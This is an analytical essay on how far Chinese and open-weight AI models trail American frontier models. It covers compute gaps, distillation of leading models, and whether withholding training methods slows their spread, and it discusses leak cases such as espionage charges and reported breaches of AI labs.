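Chinese models do worse than open-weight ones on the same index. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most Chinese models are open-weight and vice versa, but Meta's Llama models are open-weight and American, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. The career advice group 80,000 Hours puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

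The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests instead of collecting published scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated corporate network, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

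GLM-5.2 matched models that came out before a large jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than any model AISI had tested before. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. A model can match the frontier of four months earlier and still need much longer than four months to reach the current one.

Results from soon after a model's release can make the gap look smaller than it is, as they did for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. Artificial Analysis ranked it third that month. By mid-September it was ninth because four American companies had released better models, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of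 AI* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the two governments put K3 closer to six months behind.

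Measurements from autumn 2026 are at the upper end of the earlier range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tests. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a projection that the gap could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. It also gives current scores on Artificial Analysis's index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

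| Followers | Measure | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index | January – May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Chinese | Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 months (4–14) |
| Open-weight | AISI cyber tests | Models of January – September 2025 | 6–10 months |
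| Open-weight | AISI cyber tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Chinese, open-weight | AISI and CAISI cyber tests | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Open-weight | Epoch AI cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true gap is probably longer than the general indexes indicate. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Epoch AI finds it plausible that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. Some of the difference may instead arise because evaluators often run open models through hosting companies, which may run them badly.

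ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months is the writer's personal estimate.

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the compute gap differ by a factor of about three. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI uses a factor of ten. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

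Comparisons between whole countries give smaller ratios. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a factor of five. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. But both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so the national ratio can differ a lot from the ratio between each country's best-equipped laboratories, which is the relevant one for the lag between their models.

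The figures for individual models are roughly consistent with a tenfold gap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5, less than six months older, took about 11 times as many (6.6 × 10²⁵) and scored only 1.8 points higher on the index. xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If they are roughly right, Chinese developers can come close to an American model within half a year using a small fraction of its compute, and American developers differ greatly from one another in efficiency.

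### What a lag of a few months is worth

The lags can be turned into compute multipliers under a strong assumption. Suppose that a laboratory has all the software progress of the last L months to itself, and that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. Its exclusive methods are then worth

multiplier = g^(L/12)

For example, four months of exclusive progress gives a multiplier of about 1.4 if g is 3 and 2.2 if g is 10, the rate Anson Ho guessed for the field. Seven months, the average Chinese lag, gives 1.9 or 3.8. Fourteen months, the longest Chinese lag, gives 3.6 at the slower rate and about 15 at the faster one. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a multiplier of 10 takes two years, which is longer than any lag in the table.

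These multipliers could be too high or too low. The formula attributes the whole delay to methods, although the followers also have less compute, so it overstates what the methods are worth. It also assumes that rivals discover nothing for themselves. But if followers can match a leader's model without learning how it was trained, the lag in methods is longer than the lag in models, and the multiplier is too low.

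### What lag the compute gap predicts

A second illustration starts from compute and asks how large a lag to expect. Suppose that the leaders' training compute grows 5x a year, that software progress is 3x a year, and that everyone has the same methods on any given date. The leaders' effective compute then grows 15x a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute is where the leaders were when their effective compute was a tenth of its present level:

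lag = ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

On the same assumptions, a 16-fold compute shortage implies a lag of 12 months. ChinaTalk reports that IFP calculated a lag of about 13 months from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. A 16-fold gap equals 13 months only if effective compute grows about 13x a year, so IFP's growth rate must be close to the one assumed here. Both figures are therefore the same kind of prediction, and their agreement adds little evidence.

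The observed lags of four to seven months are shorter than these predictions. Followers would then be more efficient than the leaders, or something else would be helping them. But the conclusion depends heavily on the inputs:

- **The size of the compute gap.** With the fivefold national ratio instead of the tenfold one, the predicted lag is seven months. That matches the Chinese average, and nothing remains to explain.
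- **The growth of training compute.** Leading models for two and a half years after GPT-4 mostly used less than three times its compute. If training compute grows 2x a year instead of 5x, a tenfold shortage predicts 15 months, and the followers look much better.
- **The rate of software progress.** At 10x a year, the predicted lag falls to seven months.
- **Equal methods.** If the leaders have better private methods, the predicted lag is longer, and the followers must be getting even more help from elsewhere.

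The calculation also assumes that each laboratory spends the same share of its compute on training. A Chinese company that serves fewer customers or runs fewer experiments could use a larger share of its chips to train the models that outsiders compare.

Ho doubts that followers are simply more efficient, because experiments need compute and some methods work better at scale. He points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scarce compute may still push followers to try risky ideas, since a failed run costs them less than it would cost a company training a model many times larger, and DeepSeek has produced notable inventions.

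Ideas also leak from the leaders to the followers, as they do between firms in other industries. Ho cites an economics paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. He notes that the measures aren't directly comparable, but a benefit of that size would hardly make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The leaders also learn from the followers, who publish more.

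### Distillation

This leaves distillation from the leaders' models, which Ho considers the most convincing explanation.

American companies say that Chinese developers do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that April. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges, concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In September Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

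China denies the accusation. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in meetings with American counterparts, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, and its allegations support that campaign. But Reuters found independent evidence that distillation of American models is common in China. It reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which describe companies and universities using American models to generate training data by answering questions, writing code and solving hard problems. The documents mostly concern smaller models, and they don't show how much the leading laboratories gained.

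A lab needs surprisingly little text to distill a stronger model. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. If each of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that text it used for training.

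Ho calls the evidence on how much compute distillation saves patchy. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a difficult science test, and orders of magnitude less on the MATH benchmark. This large difference suggests that single benchmarks are unreliable for estimating the savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Because the savings are in different things (compute, tokens and parameters), Ho concludes only that distillation can probably cut compute several-fold. He doubts that it covers a tenfold compute gap.

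Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA. The version distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, a 7-billion version 49.1% and a 1.5-billion version 33.8%. Scores on MATH fell much less, from 97.3% for R1 to 83.9% for the smallest model. A distilled model may score close to its teacher on the tests its developers chose and do much worse on others. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do badly on questions that depend on remembering facts.

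IFP went further than Ho and estimated how many months distillation saves. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its estimate partly on the R1 experiments and concluded that distillation removes about 6.5 months of the 13-month lag that China's shortage of compute would otherwise cause. 80,000 Hours describes this as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same estimate in different units, because halving a 16-fold compute gap on a logarithmic scale leaves a fourfold gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates in the Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation.

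Beren Millidge, who credits data with most algorithmic progress, thinks these estimates are too high. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a follower an excellent start on reasoning, but he attributes the followers' progress mainly to their own reinforcement learning and does not expect them to slow much if they lose access to American models. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the operations Anthropic described had very mixed effects. He says most distillation uses a model to clean up existing data, although outputs aimed at one weak area can bring very large improvements there. Toner told the Senate that other factors matter at least as much as distillation.

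ChinaTalk's writer, by contrast, suspects that American progress has helped Chinese developers by more than the 6.5 months. He prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can wait a few months and then buy, for a tenth of the price, the same training environments that American laboratories commissioned. Its staff also read blog posts and hear gossip about which techniques work, and a government may steal what the company can't buy. By this account, leaked methods have already shortened the lag, which makes it harder to infer what the remaining secrets are worth.

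A natural experiment began in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect systematic copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year over the next few generations of models if IFP is right, but barely change if Millidge is right.

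The result may be hard to interpret. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. In coding, customers can still see a model's actions when its reasoning is hidden, so a developer can copy the actions and check the code by running it. The American government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore come from either the safeguards or the chip rules.

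### Capability without the method

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a company copy a leading model's abilities without learning the methods behind them. Answers to a mathematics problem, for instance, show the steps that solve it, but not how the leading developer chose its rewards, built its practice tasks, or mixed its data. A company can therefore match the model and still be unable to make the next one, so followers are further behind in methods than the lag between models suggests.

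ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to share this view. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reasoning, which was that distillation replicates what Claude can already do and could at best keep narrowing the gap without really surpassing Claude. The Information gave another motive, avoiding the White House's anger, and he may have had both.

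The argument has a limit. If Millidge is right that most progress comes from data, a follower that collects a leader's outputs has obtained much of what made the leader's model good, because those outputs are some of the best training data. Chinese companies also develop their own methods, so they do not depend entirely on copying.

The two calculations above can be combined to show how much distillation could be hiding. If C is the compute gap, M is the leaders' advantage in methods, and D is the compute saving that followers get from distillation and other help, then

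lag in years = ln(C × M ÷ D) ÷ ln(15)

A lag of 6.5 months means that C × M ÷ D is about 4.3. The table gives illustrative values of M for different values of C and D. An M below 1 means that the followers' methods are better than the leaders'.

| Compute gap | No help | Help worth 4x | Help worth 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.9x | 3.5x | 8.7x |
| 10x | 0.4x | 1.7x | 4.3x |
| 16x | 0.3x | 1.1x | 2.7x |

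The middle column, which is closest to Ho's "several-fold" saving and to IFP's estimate, puts the leaders' advantage in methods between 1.1x and 3.5x. In the first column, a 16-fold compute gap with no help would require followers to be almost four times as efficient as the leaders, which Ho's arguments make unlikely. The top right corner comes close to Aschenbrenner's 10x, but it assumes a small compute gap and more help from distillation than Ho expects. If the leaders' unreleased models make the true lag two or three months longer, every value in the table rises by about three-quarters.

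M also includes better data, better engineering, and published methods that the followers have not yet mastered. Unpublished insights alone must therefore be worth less than M, unless the leaders are worse at some of these other things.

### Aschenbrenner's predicted divergence

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected closed models to pull far ahead of open ones within a couple of years, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. The assumptions above allow a rough estimate of how far. If open developers had gained nothing from software progress after June 2024, while their compute grew as fast as everyone else's, the leaders' methods would have been ten times better than theirs by June 2026, at Aschenbrenner's rate of software progress. Open models' lag would have grown by about ten months, from roughly three to 13.

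Epoch AI puts the lag in early 2026 at four months, or six on the stricter test. AISI's measurements on cyber tasks show the lag shrinking between 2025 and June 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that in each successive era of model development, open developers have taken about half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model. Anthropic, which has reason to emphasize American leadership, conceded in its essay on 2028 that Chinese laboratories are not far behind on model intelligence. The divergence Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared in released models by the date he gave.

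His case is still stronger than that result suggests. His forecast applied only if the secrets didn't leak. Distillation and rented American chips also helped followers keep up, which doesn't show that the leaders' methods are weak. The best evidence for a growing gap would come from the leaders' unreleased models, which outsiders can't score on an index. Even before the new restrictions, Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening.

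The strongest recent support for Aschenbrenner is the longer lags of six to seven months from autumn 2026. But they come from different tests than the four-month figure, and cyber tests had already given lags of six to ten months in 2025. The increase could therefore come from the choice of tests, and Epoch AI has not yet repeated its general measurement for the second half of 2026. If the increase is real, the new restrictions on chips and model outputs probably did not cause it, because Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in August. The leaders' larger supply of compute could explain it equally as well as secret training methods.

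## Whether withholding methods would slow their spread

Some people want the most capable AI to spread slowly, so that governments and developers have time to make it safe. Keeping training methods secret seems like one way to give them that time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a list of measures for governing AI in his newsletter. Its entries on avoiding proliferation include making algorithmic secrets and model weights (a model's trained parameters) hard to steal.

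Not publishing a method is the easiest part of keeping it secret. It costs the leading laboratories little, since they already withhold most of their methods for commercial reasons. But it does nothing about spies, departing employees or rivals who make the same discovery. Withholding a method therefore slows its spread only if four premises hold:

- The method is worth a lot to whoever would otherwise get it.
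- It stays exclusive long enough to matter.
- Publication is the main way others would get it.
- Nothing else gives them the same capability.

Whether a premise holds can depend on how much compute the recipient has. A state-backed programme might have nearly as much as the leaders, a well-funded company a tenth as much, and a small group only a few dozen rented chips.

### What a method is worth in months

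A recipient that lacks a method can usually reach the same capability later, by adding compute and using the better methods that other people publish. If the missing method has a compute multiplier of m, and the recipient's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the wait is

delay in months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(G)

Suppose published software progress gives everyone a factor of 3 a year. A state programme that also expands its training compute fivefold each year has a G of 15, and a company that doubles its compute has a G of 6. A small group with a fixed budget has only the published progress, so its G is 3.

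| Recipient | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay without a 1.2x method | Delay without a 3x method | Delay without a 10x method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed programme | 15x | 0.8 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Company with a tenth of the compute | 6x | 1.2 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Small group | 3x | 2 months | 12 months | 25 months |

The small group waits longest for every method because it can't buy more compute to make up for a missing method. This fits the MIT finding that efficiency matters most below the frontier, and it suggests that the weakest groups would gain the most from obtaining withheld methods, relative to what they have.

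The longer delays are upper limits, because a group's wait ends as soon as it gets the method some other way. A 10x method that stays exclusive for four months delays the small group by four months, not 25. The known secrets lasted about 6 to 22 months from first private use, and much less from first public sign, so exclusivity would usually run out before the small group had made up for lacking a large secret.

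The table also gives each method the same value for everyone, but some methods gain value with scale. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method behaved the same way and gave the leaders a multiplier of 10, a company training with a tenth of their compute would get about 4x. For about $90,000, a small group could rent 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a month and perform about 5 × 10²² operations, over a thousand times fewer than Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5. At that scale the method would probably be useless. A small group therefore gains most from secrets that work at any scale, and published methods of that kind mostly gave small gains.

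### How methods leave without publication

Several recent cases show how a method could get out of a laboratory that published nothing. Most involve allegations, and none proves that a rival used stolen methods to train a better model.

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. He had allegedly copied more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to the announcement as printed in Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024), the files covered the building blocks of Google's data centres, including the software that assigns work to its chips. The files would help a competitor run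 a large cluster efficiently, so their value lay more in engineering than in training recipes.

The Justice Department charged Ding with theft in 2024 but did not allege that he gave either company specific data he stole from Google, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024). Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), however, said that he had been indicted for sharing the secrets with the two companies. Citing the indictment, Axios also reported that he was thought to have begun the theft in 2021, more than two years before his arrest. A company that loses a method this way may still believe that no one else has it.

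On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with illegally intercepting conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to prosecutors, executives discussed sensitive research and proprietary technology in the room, and the recorder had been there since about 28 September. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

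Much about the case remains unproven. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family often spoke with the engineer and wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. His attorney denies any foreign subterfuge, and authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government took part or received anything. If the allegations are true, somebody thought conversations were worth secretly recording, which fits Aschenbrenner's belief that a few minutes of talk can convey many of the key secrets.

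The same Indian Express report describes a weakness that matters more for training methods than a single recorder does. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. Aschenbrenner's plan for defending secrets relied on restricting the details of each breakthrough to a few dozen people, so that defence did not yet exist if thousands could look them up. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One of the newspaper's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

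Outsiders also broke into OpenAI's systems that July, when researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to find a flaw in the software behind the company's discussion forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they collected login tokens, some of which also gave access to employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one account they could read files in a repository called Monorepo, which people familiar with OpenAI's systems describe as holding the company's algorithmic secrets. The researchers avoided sensitive files, so they couldn't say for certain what the repository contained. They proposed one harmless edit to prove they had access, then reported the flaw. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and code changes. A hostile intruder might have read much more, but there is no evidence that one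 did.

Cathedral, a start-up that sells cybersecurity services to the American government, got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal Slack messages. Anthropic says the intruders did not reach source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

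Slack messages can be valuable even without the code. A former OpenAI researcher, cited in Lebanon24's Arabic summary of a Vox report, thinks such conversations could reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, and Inc. Russia reports no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws. Cathedral has a commercial reason to alarm its customers. Its board includes Marc Andreessen, who guessed years earlier that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

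Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further than any of these cases, saying he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV gives no evidence for the claim, and Coxon has an interest in it because he campaigns for stricter vetting of staff. Working at both companies would have shown him how easily a spy could operate there, but that doesn't mean he identified one. The companies do treat the threat as real. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

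### Why a leak is hard to prove

The shortage of proven transfers is weak evidence that they don't happen, because a victim would struggle to show that a rival had used its methods. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that former employees had allegedly taken. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, xAI alleged that one had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another had copied source code before joining OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed the claims because xAI gave no plausible reason to think that OpenAI had encouraged its new employees to take anything, and didn't allege that OpenAI had received or used the material. The judge therefore didn't decide whether xAI's methods had influenced OpenAI's models.

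The analysis argues that this would have been the harder question. In an ordinary case, a company can point to visible evidence, such as a competitor suddenly calling its customers or reproducing its software bugs. Nobody can look at a language model and tell which training code produced a given ability. Courts have sometimes relied instead on how quickly a competitor developed its product. In a dispute between the self-driving car companies WeRide and AllRide, an expert said that nobody could have independently developed what AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left. The court blocked AllRide partly on that basis. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide.

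How quickly a rival matched a method would be much less convincing evidence of theft in a case between frontier laboratories. Rivals matched o1 within months because they knew the goal was reachable and already had most of what they needed. A court that treated speed as proof of theft would often be wrong, and a laboratory that saw a competitor match its new method within a month would not know whether it had a spy.

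Trade secret law gives laboratories only limited help in keeping methods exclusive. Courts can punish an employee who copies files if the company has a record of the copying, but they will rarely stop a competitor from benefiting from what a new employee remembers.

### What withholding adds when other routes stay open

Leaks shorten the benefit of withholding without necessarily removing it. Suppose that a rival would take eight months on average to discover a method for itself, and that it would take 12 months on average for the method to leak. If both happen at random and at steady rates, the rates add:

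average wait = 1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/12) = 4.8 months

Publishing at once would reduce the rival's wait to zero, so withholding delays the rival by 4.8 months even with no improvement in security. Halving the rate of leaks would raise the wait to six months, and stopping them completely would raise it to only eight, because the rival would still make the discovery itself.

Withholding methods does less to slow a rival who is good at stealing them. If methods leak after two months on average, withholding them delays the rival by only 1.6 months, and perfect security would add more than six months. Against such a rival, most of the possible delay comes from guarding the method rather than from not publishing it.

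Real methods won't spread at steady rates. A public demonstration speeds up discovery for everyone, as o1's did, and one breach can expose dozens of methods in a day. The calculation still shows why leaks matter less for some recipients than others, because how soon each one gets a method depends on the fastest route open to it.

### A state-backed programme

A state programme would gain the most from a leak. It could use scale-dependent methods at full scale, and if it had as much compute as the leaders, their private methods might be their only advantage over it. But a state also depends least on publication, because it can employ its own researchers and send spies. Aschenbrenner expected intelligence agencies to put billions of dollars and thousands of people into AI once they understood its importance.

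A security expert reportedly thought that even after a crash programme of private security, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI system if this were its top priority. Reducing the probability to single digits would, in the expert's view, take something close to a government project. Training methods are likely to be harder to protect than weights, because a method may fit in a notebook, while weights are enormous files that defenders can watch for.

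More compute can also make up for a missing method. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres together roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*. A secret method that doubled their compute efficiency would help them as much. In November 2026 the American government restricted this remote access, which may have slowed Chinese developers as much as withholding several of the ordinary 1.2x discoveries Amodei describes.

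The semiconductor industry shows that know-how spreads fastest when it needs little equipment. South Korean authorities found that former Samsung employees who helped start the Chinese memory maker CXMT had left with production techniques copied by hand into notebooks. Yet China still cannot make the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips need. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that stolen AI code is easier to use than stolen chip designs because the thief doesn't have to build a factory. This is true for a state that already has a large computing cluster, but a state without the chips would have difficulty using a stolen method that depends on scale.

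Withholding methods would by itself do little against a state programme that was trying hard to steal them. It might delay their spread by months if the programme were not yet trying, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's probably wasn't. That advantage would disappear once China decided the methods were worth stealing.

### A company with a tenth of the compute

A company in this position, such as a leading Chinese developer, has the most to gain from published frontier methods because it has the chips to use them, the staff to understand them, and a large enough deficit that a multiplier of 3 would matter a great deal. If the leaders' advantage in methods is between 1.1x and 3.5x, as the lag between released models suggests, publishing everything would close between almost none and about half of a tenfold compute gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

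Publication is probably a more important route for this company than for a state. Without a paper, it must test ideas itself, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai show that followers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. It could use a paper to decide which experiments to skip. Withholding methods therefore seems likely to work best against this company, though the result would be a delay of some months.

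However, the company can get much of the capability through distillation without the method, and it can hire the leaders' former employees or buy similar training data from their suppliers. If American models are closed off and stop being a useful source of training data, the leaders' private methods will matter more, because the company will have to make its own progress. Withholding methods and limiting distillation would therefore strengthen each other, since either one alone would be easy to get around.

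### A small group with little compute

In the table of delays, not knowing a method sets a small group back the most, but two features of the group's position make this less important than it looks.

A group without access to unpublished methods can still use the detailed accounts that DeepSeek and others have published of how they train their models. Withholding a new method that gives a 3x efficiency gain would leave the group a year behind where it could have been, but it would still be using recipes that were close to the state of the art a year or two earlier.

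More importantly, the group can download an open-weight model instead of training one, and use its chips to adapt that model to its purposes. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took about 120 times as many operations as the group could perform in a month with its 64 rented chips. Even if a leaked method made training 10 times as efficient, the group would still need about 12 times as much compute as it has to train such a model.

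A small group's access to capable models depends mostly on whether well-funded companies keep releasing weights, which frontier laboratories influence only indirectly. If the laboratories' secrecy delays an open-weight developer by four months, the small group gets an equally capable model about four months later. Withholding methods from the company with a tenth of the compute therefore also delays everyone who depends on its releases, so that company is the most important of the three recipients even for someone who worries only about terrorists.

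Withheld methods that work at small scale would matter more to small groups if governments effectively restricted open weights, because those groups would have to do more of their own training. The White House reportedly plans to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. Older open models would remain available, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

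### Why a few months might be enough

Defenders of withholding can accept all this and reply that even a few months' lead is worth having. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down their AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, each month that a secret adds to the lead can be used for testing and safeguards. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, and that a lead of one or two months would give none.

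The argument depends on someone using the lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could do that. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. She argues that anxiety about China drives the debate more than measured gaps do. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who thinks this way would use an extra month to go faster, so withholding methods would still delay their spread but wouldn't improve safety.

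Months of exclusive progress could also become more valuable if AI systems speed up AI research. If software progress stays at 3x a year, three months of exclusive progress give a multiplier of 1.3x. If progress became five times as fast, the same three months would give almost 4x. If the starting rate is instead 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the same speedup would raise the multiplier from 1.8x to about 18x, which is already within Aschenbrenner's range.

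This calculation assumes that only the leader speeds up. Suppose the rival's research speeds up just as much, and that it would previously have needed eight months to find the leader's methods. At 3x a year, an eight-month lead gives a 2.1x advantage. If both sides work five times as fast, the rival needs only 1.6 months, and the leader's advantage is still 2.1x. Faster research makes secrecy about methods more powerful only if the leader also keeps its best research models away from the rival. A thief who got the weights of a model that could do AI research would not need the old secrets, because the model could look for new ones. Aschenbrenner considered this the most frightening scenario.

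### A breakthrough that nobody else has

The value of past secrets may be a poor guide to the value of the next one. If current methods stop improving for lack of data, as Aschenbrenner expected, exclusive use of a new training method, even briefly, could be worth more than years of 1.2x improvements.

Reasoning training, the closest example, stayed exclusive for about a year. Most of that time was before the public announcement, when OpenAI had not revealed even that the method worked. To keep a new paradigm exclusive for longer, a laboratory would have to avoid releasing any product that showed what the paradigm could do, and few companies that need revenue could do that for long.

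Aschenbrenner draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn that a bomb was possible. Niels Bohr refused, saying that secrecy must never enter physics, and most others rejected the idea until the military importance of fission became clear. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrecy began just in time. The physicists could agree because there were few of them, and governments soon took control of the work and kept it from the public. AI laboratories, by contrast, sell their results to millions of customers, each of whom can see what the models do.

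### One laboratory or several

A laboratory that withholds a method achieves little if another one publishes the same discovery. Suppose that four laboratories have a method and that each has a 20% chance of publishing it, or revealing it some other way, in the next six months. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 59%

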